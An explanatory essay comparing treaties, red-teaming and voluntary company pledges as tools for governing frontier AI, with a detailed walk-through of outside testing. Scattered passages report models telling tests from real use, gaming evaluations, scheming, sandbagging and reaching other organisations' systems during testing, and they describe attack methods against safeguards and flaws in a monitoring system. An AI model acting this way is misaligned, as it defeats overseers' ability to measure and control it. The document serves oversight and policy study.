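# Treaties, Red Teams and Voluntary Commitments as Tools for Governing Frontier AI

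## The three tools and what counts as a track record

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images or programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts their risks into three groups: malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and systemic effects on jobs and personal autonomy.

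Besides ordinary national law, governments and companies have three main tools for managing these risks. States can conclude treaties with one another. Developers or outsiders can red-team a model, which means attacking it in tests to learn how it fails. Companies can make voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct. The tools combine easily. For example, the first of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 was to red-team their models, and a treaty could oblige states to require the same tests by law. The dispute is over which tool will still restrain a company or a government once restraint goes against its interests.

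### Whom each tool binds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the essential point is that the states have decided to bind themselves. A treaty can have any title, such as "convention" or "protocol". The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on European security, was not a treaty because its drafters deliberately left it without legal force. An oral understanding is not a treaty under this definition either. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. "SI" stands for "super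 intelligence", the US administration's current term for advanced AI.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, meets the definition. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material, and the agency's board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

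Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs act as its adversary and search for failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regularly tested nuclear power plants this way since 1991, through "force-on-force" inspections in which a mock adversary force stages commando-style attacks and the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC judges the plant against the "design basis threat", its description of the attacker that a plant must be able to repel. Each site now has at least one such inspection every three years, according to the NRC; before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the interval was about eight years. Power Magazine reported alongside figures for 2014 that when any security inspection finds a weakness, the NRC makes sure that the operator corrects it immediately or puts compensatory measures in place.

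A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a stated way, made without a legal duty to do so. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency, through its 33/50 Program, invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Each company chose whether to join and how much to promise. Outsiders could follow the results because a separate law already required plants to report their releases, but a company that missed its pledge broke no rule.

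| Tool and example | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: the NPT | The states that have joined | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency | A report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| Red-teaming: mock attacks on US nuclear plants | Plant operators, through federal security regulations | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Immediate correction or compensatory measures |
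| Voluntary commitment: the 33/50 Program | Nobody in law | Anyone who reads the published release figures | Damage to reputation at most |

A red-team exercise without regulations behind it would bind nobody, and its findings matter only if someone has the power and the will to act on them. Even with a regulator in charge, the stringency of the test can change. A 2026 revision to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) security tests relies more on plant operators' resources to develop the attack scenarios, although the NRC keeps its authority to review and approve them. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the commission has almost entirely dismantled the stronger security regime it built after the 2001 attacks.

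Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others comply, such as through inspections or satellite images. Enforcement is the consequences that follow a detected breach, such as fines, trade restrictions or expulsion. Breakout time is the time a party needs to go from open violation to a decisive advantage. If the other parties need six months to agree on a response and breakout takes three, the agreement offers them little protection against a determined violator.

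### Adoption, compliance and effect

A claim that one of these tools "worked" can refer to adoption, compliance or effect. Adoption is who joined. Compliance is whether those who joined did what they promised. Effect is what changed compared with what would have happened without the treaty, test or pledge.

Adoption is the easiest of these to count, but it can be weak evidence of the other two. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. A state that signs must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes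 on the full obligations only when it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio explained in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly, "signing is easy, complying is harder"; 2026). Only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026. It declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted three months before signing the convention. For private companies, the only ratification so far therefore adds little to what EU law already required.

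Compliance can be measured only if a commitment is precise enough to tell when a company has broken it. To score the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, built 30 yes-or-no indicators because they found no criteria in the text for judging compliance. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign and, on a strict reading, commit to very little. In the September round, the White House tied the scope to each signatory's own most advanced model.

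Effect is harder still to establish, largely because of selection effects: those who join an agreement often intended to do what it requires anyway. Take an invented example. Ten firms that together emit 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year join a voluntary programme whose target is a 30% cut within three years. Three years later they emit 700 tonnes. All ten have complied, and the organisers announce that the programme has removed 300 tonnes a year. But in the three years before they joined, the same firms had gone from about 1,430 tonnes to 1,000, which is also a cut of 30%, because they were replacing old equipment. At that rate they would have reached 700 tonnes with no programme at all:

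effect = counterfactual emissions − observed emissions = 700 − 700 = 0 tonnes.

Comparing members with firms that stayed out does not support the claim either. Suppose that ten such firms emitted a steady 1,000 tonnes throughout. The members now look 300 tonnes better, but they were already cutting emissions before the programme existed, and the outsiders were not. Comparing each group with its own past is more informative. The members' rate of reduction was 30% both before and after the programme began, and the outsiders' rate stayed at zero, so the programme appears to have changed neither rate.

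But past trends only estimate what would have happened without the programme. If the ten firms had no old equipment left to replace and would have managed a further 10% cut on their own, they would have ended at 900 tonnes, and the programme's effect would be a cut of 200 tonnes. Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is, as when firms with poor records join to protect their reputations and worsen the average.

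The same problem affects the evidence on AI pledges. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, and that the six best scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Signing may have made those companies more careful, or the more careful companies may have signed first, and scores from a single point in time cannot show which. The paper therefore recommends that companies report publicly on what they did for each commitment, partly to establish whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

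For red-teaming, adoption is the number of developers that submit their models to tests, and compliance is whether testers received the access and time they were promised. Effect is whether a finding led someone to fix, delay or withhold something. The number of findings is a poor measure of effect. Power Magazine reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out 195 baseline security inspections in 2014, and that 115 of them found no reportable problem. That result could mean that the sites were well defended or that the inspections were undemanding.

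### Why frontier AI is hard for all three tools

Few companies build frontier models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy that defines dangerous capability levels and the company's response when a model reaches them. A small inspectorate could therefore cover the whole field. But a single company that stays out, or a state that shelters it, can undo much of the others' restraint, and outside testers need the companies they test to give them access. The small number also makes the effect of pledges harder to measure, because there is no large group of similar companies without pledges for comparison.

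The technology also changes faster than the tools for governing it. The July 2023 commitments described the frontier by listing models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which their makers have since replaced several times. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019 and was still waiting for ratifications seven years later. Red-team results also go out of date, because a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor. Bengio and colleagues found that, over roughly the year before their report, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. They say policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

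Nuclear technology shares a third difficulty with AI, dual use, which means that the same technology can serve harmless or harmful ends. Nuclear agreements could concentrate on fissile material, a scarce physical input. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It also sets out the usual objections to the comparison, which are that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed in large part by private actors. Several of the proposals it reviews treat advanced chips as the nearest equivalent of fissile material. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Dual use also complicates red teaming and voluntary commitments. Skill at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders,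 so a red team that finds this skill in a model has not necessarily found a fault, and a company that pledges to withhold it gives up a product.

Finally, developers discover much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Engineers can estimate a missile's range from its design, and a treaty can set a limit in kilometres before anyone builds the missile. Developers have no comparable way to calculate how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A pledge to stop at a dangerous capability may therefore take effect only once the model exists, and it depends on tests that may be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use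 and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

### The tools in use, 2023 to December 2026

**Voluntary commitments.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight White House commitments in July 2023. These included red-teaming, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. A summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced another set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take during training or evaluation, according to the law firm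 Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The most recent pledge is the White House Accord of September 2026. Its six signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

**Red-teaming.** The 2023 commitments covered internal and external red-teaming, including for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. In November 2023, the United Kingdom set up a state body to test frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order on the review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called an important step (Fortune, 2026).

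**Treaties.** The Council of Europe's convention remains the only widely signed binding text on AI, and even in force it would cover little of frontier development. The Council of Europe says it does not apply to national defence, or to research and development unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A conference of the parties would monitor how members carry it out. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which is not a treaty. The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 in November to adopt a resolution that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

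## The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that companies can agree on them quickly, revise them as the technology changes, and draw on knowledge that only developers have. A pledge also avoids writing a bad rule into law, and it lets companies work out shared methods before anyone makes them compulsory. In 2026 the most prominent advocates are Trump administration officials and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta.

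### The argument for pledges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took about a week to put together. Citing an unnamed source, Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for President Xi in late September. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. He then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles the main companies could accept, and sent other executives a draft. Six companies signed on 29 September, while the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force after seven years. But the companies had little to settle, because the Accord is a single page and leaves the details of its audits for later.

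Pledges are also easier to correct than laws. The White House revised the scope of its 2023 commitments within two months of the first signatures. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 pledges, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal. Companies can also use one approach across countries with different legal systems and pursue aims other than reducing legal risk. This flexibility also lets a company weaken a promise once it becomes expensive to keep.

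Zuckerberg's main objection to binding rules is that they cause delay. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that any policy that held up a model's release, even by a month, would add significant risk to America's lead over China, as Exame's *Ligação de Zuckerberg à Casa Branca reabre disputa* (2026) reported. David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead official on AI, called a state regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He prefers a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary age ratings for films. The administration's executive order of December 2025 similarly called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and criticised "onerous" state laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence"*. The argument about delay is strongest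 against rules that make every model wait for approval, and weaker against laws that let companies carry on working while they publish information or submit to audits.

One argument for voluntary commitments is that developers are best placed to notice a dangerous capability during training, since outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them. Developers also know which safeguards they have tried and what those cost. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities.

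Some evidence suggests that pledges build shared practice. In May 2024, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds the same basic structure in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in laws in California and New York, and in a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The earliest appeared in July 2025, more than a year after Seoul. This timing fits the claim, but lawmakers might have reached the same design without the pledges.

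The people arguing for voluntary commitments have interests of their own. In August 2026 Zuckerberg objected to Trump about a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. He argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. Six weeks later he was the main drafter of the voluntary alternative.

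Companies that sign pledges can also support binding rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", Fortune reported. On the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord, he said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". Supporters of pledges disagree about what should come after them. In September 2023, the White House (2023) called its commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. The 2026 signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time.

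### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House summary of the 2023 pledge. The companies promised to:

1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
2. share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
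4. make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
6. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the voluntary commitments describe activities, which a company can carry out well or badly. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments to outside oversight did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

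The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, came closer to a limit on development. The signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it planned to keep risks below them. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk low enough. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed that promise in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

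Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Tests show that a new model can do this, so the company adds filters to block such requests. It may release the model if the filters work, but must stop if nothing does. The company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the filters are good enough. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, but it does not need their approval. It may change its approach as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

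The 2026 Accord has no equivalent promise to stop. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed instead on four layers of control and audit, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
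2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the document has no legal weight and lists what companies "should" do. Its language is firmer where the signatories declare that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

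Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They promised only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. An auditor hired by the December deadline could start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

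According to Business Standard, the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method, so each company can choose its own. Its choice of auditor may cause disputes with the administration. Eastland reported that officials distrusted many of the best-qualified groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland also reported that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

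The standard is also unsettled, because whether controls operate "as intended" depends on what the company intended. A company with modest controls that work could do better in an audit than one with demanding controls that sometimes fail. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which might eventually give auditors a common measure.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
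|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Outside check | Independent experts do part of the testing before release | Each company explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Each company hires an auditor or evaluator |
| Standard | No criteria for judging compliance | Thresholds that each company sets | Whether controls work "as intended" |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Progress on the commitments, except where disclosure would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information | Reports go to a board committee; no promise to publish them |

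### How a pledge could bind without law

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also gave a more practical reason to expect compliance: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He added that the companies would be "policing each other".

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let C be what a company loses by keeping a promise, L what it loses if others catch it breaking the promise, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money keeps its word when

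p × L > C.

If keeping a promise would delay a model at a cost of $300 million, and being caught breaking it would cost the company $1 billion, the company has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the chance of exposure is above 30%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from breaking it is $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. The Federal Trade Commission might act against deceptive claims, but otherwise the loss has to come from how the public, staff, customers, investors or rivals respond.

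A public promise gives journalists and politicians something specific to compare with a company's conduct. Reputation can restrain the company only if the promise is precise enough for people to tell when it is broken, and if they still care. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing, so it can benefit as soon as it signs. The audience can also change. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges companies had made to Biden. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their pledges, and only some explicitly said yes. Inflection AI said that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

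Employees often know about a breach long before outsiders do. They can object, resign or go public, and a company that competes for a small pool of researchers has reason to listen. This works only if these employees care more about the promise than about their jobs or shares, and if their contracts allow them to speak. Public warnings can have some force. Eastland lists recent ones from former AI company employees among the causes of the public fear that preceded the Accord.

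Zuckerberg said that the Accord should give Americans and Meta's customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A large customer could write the promise into its contract with the company, which would make it enforceable between them. To enforce it in practice, customers need to see the audit results and have another supplier to turn to. They also have to care about harm to other people. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems during testing, and the victims of such an incident may not be customers.

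Investors have a reason to enforce a pledge if the company could lose more than it gains by breaking it. That holds only when the company pays for the harm it causes. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, argued in NEPM that the American public bears the costs of unsafe decisions by AI developers, so he wants legal liability. The Accord's board committees could give investors specific directors to hold responsible, but investors also need to know what those directors do. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

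Companies can have a reason to keep a shared pledge if each expects its rivals to abandon the pledge once it does. For example, a company might gain $300 million by breaking the pledge but lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint, worth $100 million a year. Ignoring interest, the company would lose money overall if that restraint would otherwise have lasted more than three years. The calculation changes if the first company to build a much more powerful system could keep its lead permanently, because its rivals could then no longer punish it.

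For this to work, companies must be able to observe one another, and the pledge must cover every serious competitor. The Accord includes no Chinese developers. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024, but neither set of pledges ties one group's restraint to the other's. Competition law may limit cooperation even among the Accord's six signatories. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

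## The case for red-teaming and outside testing

Checking whether a company has kept its AI pledges often requires testing its models. Supporters of testing argue that it produces evidence about existing systems, needs no agreement between rival states, and can start at once. Treaties, laws and pledges would all depend on the results, because nobody can enforce a limit on a dangerous capability without a way to measure it.

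### Why its supporters favour testing

Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all argue for red-teaming and outside testing. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to check its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that outsiders struggle to judge how fast AI research is moving because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

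The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. By September 2025, CAISI had worked with OpenAI for more than a year to evaluate the abilities of the company's models in cyber, chemical-biological and other security fields, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

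METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shows how much testers can do without a treaty. It published eight evaluations, reviews and red-team exercises between March and early November 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, done with no company involvement. Anyone can download and run these models, whereas a treaty inspector would have needed China's consent to enter a laboratory there. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share non-public information about their internal use of AI.

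Such findings can inform policy debates. A report that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed some researchers, and some in the field are now calling for regulation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Outside scrutiny may also change how a company behaves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers. The paper notes that some AI companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so evidence that rivals are taking precautions could reduce the pressure to rush.

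These advantages are greatest for models that are already public, since developers control access to the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to assess as they get better at AI research.

### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red team played the Soviet side against a blue team. By the early 1970s the US Air Force was using "tiger teams" to break into its own computers. Two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described in 1974 how they had got past the protections of Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security a priority. Companies later hired specialists to attack their networks in the same way, which is called penetration testing.

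Language models face a different kind of attacker, because a person can make a model misbehave with ordinary words. To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages. They worked from March to June on successive versions of the model, first through an internal tool and finally through the phone app that customers would use.

### What the tests examine

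A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Safeguard testing examines whether an attacker can get around the protections meant to stop people from misusing that ability. A developer needs both results, because a capable model that refuses every harmful request may be safe to offer to customers, but someone who steals its weights could remove the safeguards.

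Alignment testing checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, especially when it has an incentive not to. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for "scheming", or pretending to be aligned while pursuing another aim. They counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. A poorly aligned model can also undermine a capability evaluation by deliberately doing badly.

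An audit of a company's safety framework examines the company's conduct. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A company that follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

Reviewers can make compliance measurable by turning the framework into a list of controls and checking each one. For example, if a company promises to test for biological risks before release, reviewers can check whether the tests took place, on which version of the model, and before what date. The least demanding review the paper describes uses only documents about how the company plans to govern itself. The most thorough also covers internal records, staff interviews and technical systems, and pairs a large accounting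 firm with subject experts.

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports to examine whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that one section of a later report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

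### One exercise, from threat to release

A developer might want to know whether a new model could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. Real exercises illustrate the choices involved in testing for this.

The developer usually chooses which threat to test for, often from its safety framework. It can also influence what outside assessors test. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A government institute can bring its own priorities. The developer may withhold warning signs seen during training that would have helped testers decide where to look.

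Next, the developer and the testers decide what counts as failure. They might give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, and let one group use the model and the other only a search engine. The model fails if the first group completes at least twice as many tasks. The developer's framework often supplies the threshold, and the developer should write down the criterion before anyone sees the results. A vague criterion leads to disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

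The developer then decides what access to grant. Testers might receive only the version that customers will use, or they might also get checkpoints (versions saved during training), the model's written reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A developer can also withhold a more capable version without telling the testers that it exists.

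The testers now try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, better instructions and several attempts, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. Repetition matters as well. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is

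1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A tester who allowed one attempt per task would report 20%. Testers choose their methods, but the developer usually controls the computing budget and may keep its best techniques to itself.

If the model has the dangerous ability, the testers attack its safeguards. They might disguise a request, translate it or split it into innocent-looking parts. Suppose that they make 100 independent attacks and all fail. The true success rate, r, could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty:

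(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3%.

At that success rate, someone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers choose the attacks, but the developer decides whether to tell them how its filters work. If it doesn't, the test resembles an attack by an outsider, but may miss weaknesses that an insider could exploit.

The testers report to the developer first, and the public may see much less. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI lets evaluators publish independent tests of released models, but must approve the publication of pre-release work done under a confidentiality agreement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. McCandlish argued that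 the redacted details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

The developer decides which faults to fix, and OpenAI's September principles give it time to fix them before publication. The testers should then repeat their attacks and try new ones, because a filter that blocks one wording may miss another, but they may not get the chance. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. OpenAI then told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

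Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Unless a law or contract gives the testers a veto, they can only advise. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could agree in advance to delay certain actions until it complies with the key parts of its framework. Without such a rule, managers have to weigh the testers' findings against the cost of delay after the company has paid to train the model.

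### Who runs the tests

An internal team can start testing earliest and has the most access, but it reports to the company whose product it may delay. Rival developers have the skills to test a model and no loyalty to the company that made it. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2025, it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. A company would risk more by showing a rival an unreleased model.

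Paid contractors bring outside expertise but depend on their clients for fees. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it free access to their models, which they can withdraw.

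Government institutes do not need developers' money, but their priorities can change with the government. Both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. They also rely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, so they are not fully independent of those companies.

Giving outside evaluators more access creates a security risk for the developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting evaluators, logging what they read and making them use company devices, but these measures also let developers monitor their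 evaluators.

### The embedded-evaluator promise

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training and question the people who build it.

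Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. McCandlish said that METR's November assessment of Anthropic began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

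OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table combines the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with those that NDTV and Mowshowitz reported.

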